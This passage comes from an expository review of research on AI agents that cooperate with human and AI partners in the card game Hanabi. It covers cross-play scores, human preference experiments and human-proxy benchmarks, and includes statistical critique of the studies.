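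Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game about a hidden pet. Alice sees whether it is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess scores 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Self-play agents use the light, but "on" means a dog in half of the runs and a cat in the other half, so separately trained agents score either 10 or −10 together. Agents that expect a random partner end the game for 1 point. Off-Belief agents at level 1 remove the barrier and score 5 points with every partner of their own kind.

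*Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) notes that the method excludes costless messages by design. Players in the paper's own hint-guessing game can coordinate only through such messages, so the paper treats the method's weak result there as expected. The exclusion is less of a handicap in Hanabi, because its hints always convey facts.

The next table gives the Hanabi scores under strict scoring, averaged over five training runs of each kind. The rank and colour partners are the two Other-Play networks that tend to give opposite kinds of hint.

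| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | With the rank partner | With the colour partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-Belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

Self-play and cross-play scores are nearly equal at every level, as the theory predicts. Hu and colleagues attribute the small gaps to noise in training. The Other-Play score with the rank partner is inflated because that partner is one of the five Other-Play networks in the test.

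A score of 20 in Hanabi does not show that two partners have understood each other's intentions, because a pair of level 1 agents can average almost 21 points without either inferring why the other acted. In over 60% of its plays, the level 1 agent had full information about the card's colour and rank. In most of the others it had only the rank, and the researchers found on inspection that those cards were safe to play whatever their colour.

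The effect of deeper reasoning depends on the partner. From level 2 to level 4, the average score rises by three points with the colour partner and falls by one and a half with the rank partner. Each level adds assumptions about why people or programs act as they do, and a partner may not fit them.

Hu and colleagues' 2021 evidence on human partners comes mainly from a network trained to imitate human games. They also note that their method does not capture how people discard as predictably as possible, or how they adapt to each other and form new conventions during a game. An Off-Belief agent's interpretation of past actions is fixed before it plays with a new partner.

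### Cross-play within a method and across methods

All the high cross-play scores for Other-Play come from agents that share one team's code. Two teams working from the same published description would choose many details differently, and their agents might play together less well. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this in Yokai, a cooperative game that other researchers have proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They trained Other-Play agents with 22 versions of the program that differed in network type, learning schedule and similar settings, and discarded the 11 versions that did badly in self-play.

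Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. Pairing agents that differed only in random seed was about as hard a test as pairing agents from different implementations. This supports the usual way of measuring cross-play within a method, at least for Other-Play in that game. But one team wrote all the versions, so they may vary less than programs by independent teams would. Every agent's partner was also trained by Other-Play.

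Keane Lucas and Ross Allen argued in 2022 that this last condition is the real weakness. An agent outside the laboratory may meet partners trained by any method, so they proposed judging agents by their cross-play with agents trained by other methods. They also introduced a training method for this, Any-Play, which adds an internal reward for diversity to self-play. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) compares Any-Play to training an agent with a varied population of partners, which had worked well with people in the cooking game Overcooked.

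Siu and colleagues also measured both kinds of cross-play for a common pool of about 20 agents, playing 125 games for each pairing and seating order. The Other-Play and Any-Play agents in this table were trained with the auxiliary task.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | Cross-play, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 22.0 | 16.1 |
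| Off-Belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 12.5 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 14.8 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| SmartBot (hand-coded) | 23.3 | – | 10.4 |

The learned agents score about 6 to 10 points lower with partners from other methods than with partners from their own, so agents that cooperate almost perfectly within their method can still be mediocre partners for others. Off-Belief level 4 scores highest of these agents within its method, but Other-Play, Any-Play and Off-Belief level 2 all outscore it across methods.

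The makeup of the pool may explain part of the new ranking. Six of its agents are versions of SAD or of Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues built on top of SAD. Only five are hand-coded, and one of those plays at random. A pool with more hand-coded agents, or more networks that tend to give colour hints, could produce a different ranking. Cross-play between methods is a harder test than cross-play within one, but as with any average over programs, how well it predicts play with people depends on how closely the pool resembles them.

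Lucas and Allen assumed that people would prefer the agents that did best on their measure. In the 2025 study, which Allen co-wrote, participants gave low ratings to the two agents that led on that measure, Other-Play and Any-Play.

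## Experiments in which people compared hand-coded and learned partners

People who have played with two agents can say which one they preferred, trusted and understood, and their answers may not match the teams' scores. In 2021, Siu and colleagues ran what they believed to be the first experiment to compare a hand-coded and a learned Hanabi agent in this way. Members of the same team ran a larger experiment with eight agents in 2025, and a group in Germany has since asked people to rate a human partner and two programs on the same scales.

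### SmartBot against Other-Play

The 2021 experiment used the leading hand-coded agent and the leading learned agent at the time. SmartBot averaged 23.0 points in self-play, the highest of any hand-coded agent in the researchers' survey. Other-Play, the learned agent, had the highest cross-play score. Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to like it better, because Hu and colleagues had designed its training for unfamiliar partners. SmartBot, by contrast, is built on the assumption that its partner follows the same rules.

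Twenty-nine adults took part by video call, in sessions lasting 1.5 to 2.5 hours. After a practice game, each participant played three games with one agent and then three with the other. The researchers varied the order and did not reveal which agent was playing. After every game, participants rated twelve statements from 1 to 7, among them "I understand the agent's intentions" and "I do not trust the agent". At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents. Everyone received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer received another $50.

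The average answer favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions, and all seven results were significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Participants preferred playing with SmartBot, trusted it more and found it more reliable. They felt they understood it better and that it understood them better. They also thought it was the better player and had the better grasp of the game.

Participants split only on which agent demanded more mental effort. Their comments suggest this was because some had become frustrated with Other-Play and given up on cooperating with it, so they found it undemanding. One complained after it failed to act on several hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

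### What a null result from 29 people can show

Siu and colleagues found no detectable difference in score between the two agents (p = 0.709). In their results, they write that the data do not support the idea that Other-Play did worse, but in their conclusion they call the scores similar, which is a stronger claim. An experiment can fail to detect a difference because the difference is small or because the experiment collected too little data.

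The published totals allow a rough estimate of how large a difference between the two agents could have gone unnoticed. For ten of the 29 participants, the three-game totals with the two agents differed by at least 17 points. If these differences follow a normal distribution centred near zero, their standard deviation is about 18 points. The standard error of the average difference is 18/√29, or 3.3 points over three games, which is 1.1 points per game. A 95% confidence interval would extend about 2.3 points per game to either side of the observed average difference.

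The experiment could therefore easily have missed a true advantage of two points per game for either agent. It probably would have detected an advantage as large as the 6.6 points that separated the two networks in Hu and colleagues' test with 20 people. Part of the noise came from participants playing different decks. Siu and colleagues chose this to cover a wider range of positions than a few fixed decks would.

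The p-value is also hard to interpret. The researchers' statistical model allows the effect of the agent to vary with a participant's experience and with the stage of the session. In such a model, the result listed for "agent" applies only when those other variables are zero, unless the researchers first centre them on their averages. The results for the ratings suggest that they did not. For the statement about feeling comfortable with the agent, the agent term alone favours Other-Play, and only its interaction with experience reverses the result. The p-value of 0.709 may therefore describe an imaginary participant with an experience rating of 0 on a scale that starts at 1.

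Scores rose from the first block of three games to the second (p = 0.009), and there were signs of improvement within each block (p = 0.061). Siu and colleagues attribute this to learning. They varied the order of the agents, so the improvement should not have favoured either one. But it means participants were still changing how they played when the experiment ended, and they had formed their preferences over only three games with each agent.

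### High scores with the less popular partner

Some participants scored much higher with one agent than with the other, and often the higher score was with the agent they did not prefer. The five people whose totals differed most had gaps of 28 to 57 points, where the maximum for three games is 75. Four of them did better with Other-Play. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one of them twice, and all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Participant 2, who had the highest combined total of all 29 participants, preferred SmartBot nearly as strongly.

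| Participant | Self-rated experience (1–7) | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Preference for SmartBot (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 57 | 28 | 7 |
| 19 | 7 | 68 | 48 | 7 |
| 20 | 6 | 70 | 35 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 68 | 54 | 6 |

Participant 20 averaged 23.3 points per game with Other-Play and 11.7 with SmartBot. Someone who cared only about points would have chosen Other-Play. Participants 6 and 20 both played with Other-Play first, so practice cannot explain their higher scores with it.

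These four people appear in the table because they scored well with Other-Play, so they cannot show how scores and preferences were related across the whole group. The statements that participants rated after each game are more useful for that. Agreement with "The team is playing well" and "This game went well" correlated with the score at about 0.28, so differences in score account for only about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in how well people thought a game had gone. Their ratings of their own play and of the agent's play did not correlate significantly with the score.

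Participants could see the score, so they are unlikely to have misjudged it, but they may have compared it with the score they thought the team should have reached. A player who saw a partner discard a good card may be disappointed with 20 points, while someone who expected 10 would be delighted.

### Why experienced players disliked Other-Play more

For five of the twelve statements, the gap between the agents' ratings depended on how experienced participants considered themselves. These statements concerned the team's play, its teamwork, the participant's understanding of the agent, the agent's understanding of the participant, and comfort. Siu and colleagues then split the participants into 19 experts, who had rated their experience at 6 or 7 out of 7, and ten novices, a loose label since it included anyone who chose 5. The groups gave SmartBot similar ratings, but the experts rated Other-Play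 lower on all five statements.

The tests behind this comparison have 85 degrees of freedom, which treats the 87 ratings as independent, but they came from 29 people who each rated Other-Play three times. If each person counted as one observation and the effect sizes stayed the same, the result for the team's play would fall just short of significance (p ≈ 0.07). The other four effects are larger than one standard deviation and would remain significant.

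Siu and colleagues suggest that the way experts make decisions explains this. According to a model by the psychologist Gary Klein, experts recognise a situation as a familiar type and act on that, which saves them much of the reasoning. An experienced Hanabi player knows what a hint about a newly drawn card usually means. This knowledge becomes useless or even harmful when a partner gives such hints for unfamiliar reasons, and a novice has less of it to unlearn.

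As further support, they note that experience correlated significantly with the score in games with SmartBot (0.25) but not in games with Other-Play (0.19). But the data don't show that experience helped more with SmartBot, because with about 84 games per agent, the difference between the two correlations is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.7). The printed p-value for SmartBot, 0.0023, also looks like it has a misplaced decimal point, because a correlation of that size in that many games gives about 0.02.

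A news article published by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, says that all 29 participants reported a clear preference for the hand-coded partner. The paper does not report a unanimous preference. Its tests compare the average answer with the neutral midpoint of the scale, and an average can clearly favor SmartBot even if several people preferred Other-Play. Novices also rated both agents about the same after each game, which makes a clear and unanimous preference less likely. The article's statement that people felt negatively even when the team scored well has better support, at least for the four participants in the table.

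The article also includes comments that the paper leaves out. One participant thought that SmartBot was dumb but workable, and that Other-Play seemed to know the rules but not to play like a member of a team. That participant apparently cared more about being able to work with a partner than about the partner's skill.

### Eight agents and 241 people

The 2021 experiment used only one agent of each kind, so it could not show whether people disliked learned agents in general or Other-Play in particular. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) addressed this by testing eight agents with 241 participants. Each person played four games with each of two agents, and the researchers analysed the last three games of each set. That gives up to 1,446 games and, if the agents appeared equally often, about 60 people per agent.

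The eight agents included Other-Play, Any-Play, several levels of Off-Belief Learning, and RandomBot, which plays at random. The researchers measured the agents in simulation, then compared the results with people's ratings. They published the teamwork ratings as a graph without listing the averages, so the next table shows only how the agents ranked.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play, other methods | Teamwork rating by people |
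|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 16.4 | Low |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 16.1 | Low |
| Off-Belief, levels 1, 2 and 4 | 21.3 to 24.2 | 12.5 to 14.8 | Among the highest |

People gave Other-Play a low rating, which agrees with the 2021 result, but they rated the Off-Belief agents highly. Both kinds of agent are neural networks trained without human games, so people do not dislike learned partners in general. The news article's description of AI as a frustrating teammate fits Other-Play better than Off-Belief training.

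Cross-play scores also predicted these preferences poorly, since the Off-Belief agents scored at least 1.3 points lower than Other-Play and Any-Play. Self-play scores would not have predicted them either, because the range for the Off-Belief agents includes the scores of both Other-Play and Any-Play.

One possible explanation is that a stranger can follow an Off-Belief agent without knowing a code. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because the agents also differ in their networks and training. People's ratings may also depend on which other agent they played with. Someone who has just played four games with RandomBot is likely to rate the next partner generously.

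Siu and colleagues also could not include the agents from *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which were trained to stay close to human play, because the developers had not released the models. The results therefore concern learned agents that had no human examples to imitate.

### The button for questionable moves

A rating at the end of a game does not show which moves influenced it. In the 2025 experiment, participants could press a "questionable move" button when the agent did something they found doubtful. Siu and colleagues could then look up the flagged move and see what information the agent had at the time.

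Some of these were dominated moves, which in game theory means that another move would have been at least as good whatever the other player did, and better in some cases. The researchers counted moves that, given what the agent already knew about its hand, needlessly threw away a playable card or a life.

Suppose the blue stack is at 2 and an agent has learned from two hints that it holds a blue 1. The agent almost never has a reason to play the card, because the team would lose a life, whereas discarding it recovers a hint token. If the team already has all eight tokens, the agent can give a hint instead.

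Suppose the agent knows that one of its cards is the blue 3. Playing it earns a point, while discarding it usually wastes a card the team needs. The label is slightly too strong here, because if the partner holds the other blue 3, the agent can discard its own copy to recover a token and let the partner score the point. Such cases are uncommon, and an onlooker who sees the other copy can recognise them.

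A human partner is well placed to notice dominated moves because they see the agent's cards and know which hints it has received. They can tell that such a move is a mistake without having to guess why the agent made it. The 2021 complaint about a partner that throws information away would fit a dominated move, although the comment alone does not establish that the agent had enough information to identify the card as playable.

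The clicks don't show why a person pressed the button. Someone might press it after a dominated discard, which anyone can see is a poor move, or after a hint that sets up a clever play two turns later, which is a good move but may look just as odd. A count of clicks combines these cases, and comparing the clicks with dominated moves begins to separate them.

In 2021, Siu and colleagues suggested adding a logical filter that stops a learned agent from making obvious mistakes. Having people rate the same network with and without the filter would also test whether dominated moves are one reason they dislike it. If the ratings stayed low with the filter, people would be reacting to something else about how the network plays.

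### Seven agents behind hundreds of ratings

With RandomBot excluded, people's ratings of an agent correlated 0.20 with the score they reached with it and 0.05 with its cross-play score across methods, which correspond to 4% and 0.25% of the variation in ratings. The two correlations are not directly comparable, so they don't establish that cross-play matters less to people than the score they reached.

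The human-agent score differs from game to game. A simulated measure is the same for everyone who plays with a given agent, so it takes only eight values, or seven without RandomBot. It can explain why people rate one agent above another but not why two people disagree about the same agent. This puts a ceiling on its correlation with individual ratings:

r = r_agents × √B

Here r_agents is the correlation between the measure and the agents' average ratings, with each agent weighted by its number of ratings. B is the share of the variation in ratings that lies between agents. If B were 10%, for example, a measure that predicted the average ratings perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.32 with individual ratings. A correlation of 0.05 with individual ratings would then correspond to a correlation of 0.16 with the agents' average ratings.

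Even that figure would be very uncertain. With seven agents, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 0.05 level, and a 95% confidence interval around 0.16 runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.8. Recruiting thousands more people would make each agent's average rating more precise but would not add agents. The experiment gives clear counterexamples to the idea that people prefer the agents with the best cross-play scores, but it cannot show that cross-play and preference are unrelated among Hanabi agents in general.

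Adding RandomBot makes the correlations larger, but the increase has little to do with the other agents. If seven agents' cross-play scores and ratings were uncorrelated, adding an eighth agent five standard deviations below their average on both would raise the correlation from 0 to 0.76, which would count as significant. That correlation would show only that people dislike a partner that plays at random, which nobody doubted.

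This affects the main conclusion of Siu and colleagues, who argue that a human-AI team's score predicts people's preferences less well than certain measures of the agent, including how diverse its actions are, how often it avoids dominated moves and how well it plays with other AI agents. Without RandomBot, cross-play across methods predicts preferences less well than team score does (0.05 versus 0.20). The researchers also caution that cross-play scores depend on the pool of agents and that several of their measures overlap. When seven agents differ in diversity, mistakes and cross-play all at once, no regression can reliably separate the effects of each. Any six measures that do not duplicate one another, together with a constant, would fit seven average ratings perfectly, even if the measures were random numbers.

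The result for dominated moves needs the same caution. According to the regression, an agent that discards known playable cards one percentage point more often loses nine rating points. But no agent except RandomBot made such discards more than 0.5% of the time. Across that range, the regression line implies a difference of at most 4.5 points.

Even 4.5 points is implausibly large as a direct effect. If the 0.5% refers to all of an agent's moves, which is the most generous reading, and the agent takes 30 turns per game, it would make one such discard about every seven games. About 55% of participants who played four games with it would then rate it without having seen the mistake. The agents may have made this mistake more often with people than in simulation. Otherwise, the rate is probably a proxy for some other quality shared by the agents that made more of these discards.

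### A person, Piers and a Rainbow network

These ratings don't show how people would have judged a human partner under the same conditions. A group from the Honda Research Institute Europe and the University of Lübeck made that comparison. Their pilot study, *More than Task Performance* (Attig, Wollstadt and colleagues, 2024), introduced two questionnaires and reported preliminary signs that people rated hand-coded and learned agents differently on both. The full study is *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026).

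In that study, 94 students each played two games with another person, two with Piers and two with a Rainbow network. Piers is the hand-coded agent that takes calculated risks, and the Rainbow network had learned the game by playing with Piers. The students played with the person in one session and with both programs in another, and the researchers varied the order. The researchers told the students whether each partner was a person or a program only after the two games with that partner, but before the students filled in the questionnaires.

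The perceived cooperativity scale measures how well respondents thought the partner contributed to the joint task, for instance by making its goals clear. The teaming perception scale measures how much the two felt like a team. Its three parts concern the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the respondent's own contribution. Answers run from 1 to 6, so the midpoint is 3.5.

| Average rating | Person | Piers | Rainbow |
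|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming perception | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| – Team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| – Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| – Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The students rated the Rainbow network far below the other two partners, by more than one standard deviation on both scales. They rated Piers, a 2017 program with a short list of rules, close to a fellow student, at least over two games. The gap between those two was small for cooperativity (about a quarter of a standard deviation, p = 0.021) and not significant for teaming.

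The overall teaming score overstates how highly the students rated the Rainbow network. A third of the scale covers the students' own contribution, which they rated at around 4.6 whoever the partner was, and this brings the three partners' averages closer together. Without it, the human partner would score about 4.6, Piers 4.2 and Rainbow 2.6. Attig and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that people tend to see themselves as cooperative regardless of how the game goes.

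The Rainbow network in this comparison had trained with a single partner, and earlier simulations had shown that such networks usually play badly with others. Attig and colleagues therefore expected it to do worst, which made it suitable for testing whether their questionnaires could distinguish good partners from bad ones. The same students might have rated Off-Belief agents much higher, so the comparison does not show that people generally prefer hand-coded agents to learned ones.

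Telling the students which partner was human may also have influenced their answers. If people are kinder to one another than to machines, that could explain the person's small advantage over Piers, but not the large gap between Piers and Rainbow, which were both programs. Differences in game results might explain that gap, since a partner that keeps losing games will seem uncooperative. Attig and colleagues leave it to future work to link the ratings to task performance and error rates.

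### Understanding a partner and liking it

Several questions in these studies seem to measure legibility or predictability. In the 2021 survey, Siu and colleagues used "I understand the agent's intentions" for legibility and "The agent is not a reliable teammate" for predictability. The second statement is a poor measure of predictability, because a partner can be perfectly predictable and still play badly.

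The cooperativity scale includes an item that Attig and colleagues relate to predictability. The person and Piers both averaged 3.7 on this item, and Rainbow averaged 2.3. Piers therefore seemed as predictable as a human partner, although it scored lower than the person on the scale as a whole. This is the most direct sign in these studies that people felt able to anticipate a hand-coded agent, but it comes from a single question answered from memory after two games.

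People's answers to different questions also tend to correlate. For Piers, the cooperativity ratings correlated 0.76 with a separate scale of how transparent, understandable and predictable the agent seemed, 0.76 with how competent it seemed, and 0.59 with how warm it seemed. For Rainbow, the figures were 0.62, 0.67 and 0.43. A student who thought the agent was good at the game usually also reported understanding it. Attig and colleagues note that answering all the questionnaires in one sitting may have inflated these correlations.

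So high ratings for understanding could come from a good general impression, and low ones from annoyance. This makes it hard to interpret the preference reported by the participants who averaged about 23 points with Other-Play. Two copies of a level 1 Off-Belief agent, which take every hint literally, average about 21. Teams that do better than that over three games must have coordinated fairly well, even allowing for lucky decks and partial scoring. These participants may have learned to work with Other-Play without enjoying it, or they may have played well themselves and succeeded in spite of it.

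A researcher could test how much people's liking for an agent depends on understanding it by interrupting the game. Before the agent moves, the participant would write down what they expect it to do. After receiving a hint, they would say what they think it is meant to make them do. The share of correct answers to the first question would measure the agent's predictability, and the share to the second would measure its legibility. The researcher could then compare both scores with the participants' ratings of how much they liked the agent.

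In the article by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Ross Allen, a researcher on both earlier experiments, proposed rerunning the 2021 experiment with an agent that can explain a strange move when the person asks about it afterwards. He expected that people would then trust the agent, even though it would make the same decisions as before. If he is right, people disliked Other-Play largely because they could not see the reasons for its moves.

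## Agents and substitute partners built from human play

Researchers can also train models directly on records of human games. Some of these models are agents meant to suit human partners, and others are human proxies, which take a person's place in tests. Building either kind usually starts with behaviour cloning, in which a neural network learns to predict a person's next move from what that person could see and the game so far. The resulting clone plays the move it rates most likely.

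### Training an agent to suit a clone

Hu, Wu and colleagues, in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), trained a clone on about 235,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. They kept games of every quality, with an average score of 15.9. In games outside the training set, the clone's first choice matched the person's move 63.6% of the time. Two copies of the clone averaged 19.7 points, almost four more than the people they imitated. This is partly because the clone always picks its most probable move, so it avoids a blunder that, say, only one player in ten would make in the same position.

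The usual next step is to train a second network, called a best response to the clone, or BR-BC, by reinforcement learning with the clone as its fixed partner. BR-BC averaged 23.2 points with the clone, which Hu, Wu and colleagues found suspiciously high for such a mediocre partner. The clone might, for example, happen to play the right card in response to an odd hint that nobody in the records ever gave. Training would then reward BR-BC for giving that hint, even though it would confuse a person.

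Their own agent, piKL3, reduces this risk by staying close to human habits. It picks the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ log π(a)

where Q(a) is the score it expects after action a, π(a) is the probability that a model of human play gives to that action, and λ sets how much human habits count. If the model rates one move as 12 times more likely than another, the difference in log π is about 2.5. The unusual move then has to promise 2.5λ more points to win. With λ at 0.1 that is a quarter of a point. With λ at 10 it is 25 points, the maximum for a whole game, so the agent would almost never make the unusual move.

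The researchers built piKL3 in three stages.

1. They improved the clone by letting it search ahead, with λ set around 1, 2, 5 or 10, and trained a new network to imitate the 250,000 games this produced. The setting of λ works like a dial for skill. The new model averages 21.8 points with its copy at 10 and 22.7 at 1.
2. They trained a best response to this model with λ at 0.1, so that human habits decide between moves of nearly equal value.
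3. During a real game, the agent simulates 5,000 continuations before each move. It overrides its trained network only when another move looks far better, which protects it from blunders in positions that training never covered.

### A blind test alongside human experts

To test both agents, Hu, Wu and colleagues recruited 56 people through Reddit, Board Game Arena's forum, social media and two Discord channels for Hanabi enthusiasts. Each person played one game with BR-BC, one with piKL3 and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The order was random, and nobody knew who their partner was. All players had random usernames, and the agents waited longer over close decisions so that their speed would not reveal that they were not human.

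The table shows the mean scores under strict scoring, grouped by how the testers rated their own skill.

| Testers | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Experts (14) | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Both agents outscored the experts on average, but the margins are uncertain. If we treat the scores as independent, a 95% confidence interval for piKL3's 2.6-point lead is about −1 to 6.5. The paper reports no significance test for this lead.

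The lead also averages over two groups of testers with opposite results. The 42 testers who were not experts averaged 11.7 points with a human expert, 16.7 with BR-BC and 16.5 with piKL3. These gaps of about five points are a little over twice their standard errors, but they are somewhat weaker evidence than that suggests because the grouping was chosen after the results were seen. The 14 expert testers did better with a fellow expert than with either agent. On these averages, piKL3 would have scored lower than the human experts if more than about 55% of the testers had been experts, instead of 25%.

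"Human level" is therefore a poor measure of cooperation in Hanabi. The same experts averaged 23 points with other experts and 12 with everyone else, so an agent that scores 17 could be far above or far below human level, depending on which average is used. Hu, Wu and colleagues suggest that experts can predict one another because their community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. The agents had instead learned from a website with many ordinary players, who probably resembled most of the testers.

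Experts may also not be the best human partners for beginners. The study did not pair beginners with one another or with intermediate players, who might have expected less from a hint and lost fewer lives. It also paid the experts for their time rather than their score, so they had little financial reason to adjust their play to a weaker partner.

In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games, knowing which one they were playing with and earning $0.60 per point. They averaged 21.2 points over 111 games with BR-BC and 22.2 over 113 games with piKL3. They reached a perfect 25 in 23% of games with BR-BC and 32% with piKL3. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.097 for the score and 0.058 for perfect games).

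### An agent trained with a clone of its author

A clone can also be built from far less data. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes Cyclone, which won a Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory contest for agents that play with unfamiliar people. Cyclone scores each legal action on 12 factors, such as the chance of playing a playable card or of losing a life. It multiplies each factor by a weight and picks the action with the highest total. For example, if a successful play has a weight of 1 and a safe discard has a weight of 0.1, playing a card with a 50% chance of being playable scores 0.5, which is more than discarding it would score.

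Kantack recorded 376 of his own decisions and looked for the weights that best reproduced them. The best set matched his choice 64% of the time. He then searched for new weights that would score well with this clone as a partner, and entered that version in the contest.

The new weights suggest that training with a human-like partner made Cyclone more inclined than a version trained in self-play to single out playable cards in its hints, but less inclined to assume that a card its partner singles out is playable. Kantack explains that people more often single out cards that are not playable. Intentional also gives hints as invitations to play but does not read them that way. Its designers wrote this into its rules, while Cyclone learned something similar by playing with a clone.

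Cyclone averaged 16.5 points with 21 people, about four more than an Off-Belief agent in the same contest. Kantack calls this the highest score yet reported with people, ahead of Other-Play's. But the paper does not explain how lost games were scored, so the comparison with Other-Play is unreliable. The number of games is also unclear, because two games for each of 21 players would make 42 per agent, but the paper reports at least 49.

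The result shows that an agent can benefit from a model of one person and still play well with others. Kantack trained no agent on a clone of anyone else, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of person matters. Cyclone also had human input beyond those 376 decisions, because he consulted several intermediate players when choosing the 12 factors. The contest results cover only one version of Cyclone, so the factors might have contributed more to its performance than the clone did. The 64% match is also somewhat inflated, because he measured it on the same decisions he had used to choose the weights.

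### A standard set of human proxies

Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat, so a good proxy for human players would let researchers compare agents under identical conditions. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built four proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They first trained clones on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live in which players followed the community's published conventions.

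The clones were fragile. When they played with their own copies, they scored zero in 11 to 18% of two-player games and 66 to 76% of three-player games. The researchers therefore trained them further in self-play, minimising

(1 − λ) × (loss for playing badly) + λ × (distance from the clone)

with λ between 0.1 and 0.3. The distance term measures how far the proxy's choice of moves departs from the clone's. In a separate test, they left this term out. The resulting agent still scored well with its own copy but played poorly with the clone it had started from, and its match with people's moves dropped from 67% to 33%.

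After this training, the proxies averaged about 23 points with copies of themselves in two-player games and 21 in three-player games, and hardly ever scored zero. Dizdarević and colleagues then checked whether the proxies still played like people. The two-player proxies predicted 63% of the moves in unseen human games, three to eight percentage points below the clones. They gave a hint on 45% or 48% of the turns when they had a token, compared with 47% for people. When they played a card, they had about as much information on its colour and rank as people did.

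In the challenge, other researchers try to build an agent that plays well with these proxies using few human games. They may train it on 3,079 released games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. The proxies and the rest of the data stay private so that nobody can tune an agent to them. Entrants register in advance and connect to the proxies over the internet for 1,000 games in each setting.

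Dizdarević and colleagues tested several agents themselves. The table shows the mean scores with the proxies under strict scoring.

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 21.0 | – |
| BR-BC | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-Play | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Clone with further self-play | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.9 | 14.6 |
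| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| Clone | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| *The proxies themselves* | 22.8 | 20.9 |

BR-BC and the two agents labelled as clones used the released human games. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a varied population of partners, in this case 36 self-play agents at four stages of training. DeepSeek-R1 is a language model.

An Off-Belief agent that had never seen a human game led the two-player list. A clone trained on only the small released set was almost useless as a partner, but an agent trained to respond to such a clone scored 19.4, so a clone that plays badly can evidently still provide good information about how people play.

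The challenge also has an optional part in which agents predict what people did in unseen games. The clone ranked first among the tested agents in both two- and three-player games, while BR-BC ranked second to last with two players and last with three. In two-player games, the clone's prediction error was 0.86 and BR-BC's was 10.8, on a scale that heavily penalises confident mistakes. An agent can therefore predict people's moves fairly well and still be a very poor partner, and it can be a good partner even if it would choose quite different moves from theirs.

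In the three-player games, an agent under test sometimes controls two of the three seats, so its score partly reflects how well it plays with a copy of itself.

### What a proxy cannot reproduce

All the checks on the proxies compare them with clones or records from the same community. Dizdarević and colleagues leave a test with human participants to future work and call it the ultimate validation. Until someone runs that test, we do not know how closely an agent's score with the proxies, which are models of hanab.live players, matches its score with the players themselves.

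A proxy probably differs from a person in how it adapts. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that a proxy's behaviour is not static, because it can respond to what has happened in the current game. But it has no memory of earlier games, while a person can learn an agent's habits. Experts averaged 19.3 points in their one blind game with piKL3, while the experts in the repeated games averaged 22.2. The agent did not learn between games, so some of this gain may have come from people getting used to it. The size of this effect is uncertain because the two groups also differed in what they knew about their partner and how they were paid.

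Another is confusion. A player who loses a life after following a hint may distrust the next hint, stop giving hints or take a wild risk. To copy this, a proxy would need many records of games that went wrong. The lowest scores in the proxies' training data are 1 point for two players and 2 for three, so under strict scoring the data appear to contain no games that ended on a third misplay. Yet about one in five of the games that Fukushima and colleagues collected from the same website ended that way.

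The records also come from people playing with other people who largely shared their conventions, so they contain little evidence of how those players would react to a hint that no human partner would give. The proxy's network will still respond to such a hint, but nothing in the data ensures that a person would respond the same way. An agent with strange habits might therefore score higher or lower with a proxy than it would with people, and these are the agents we most need to test reliably.

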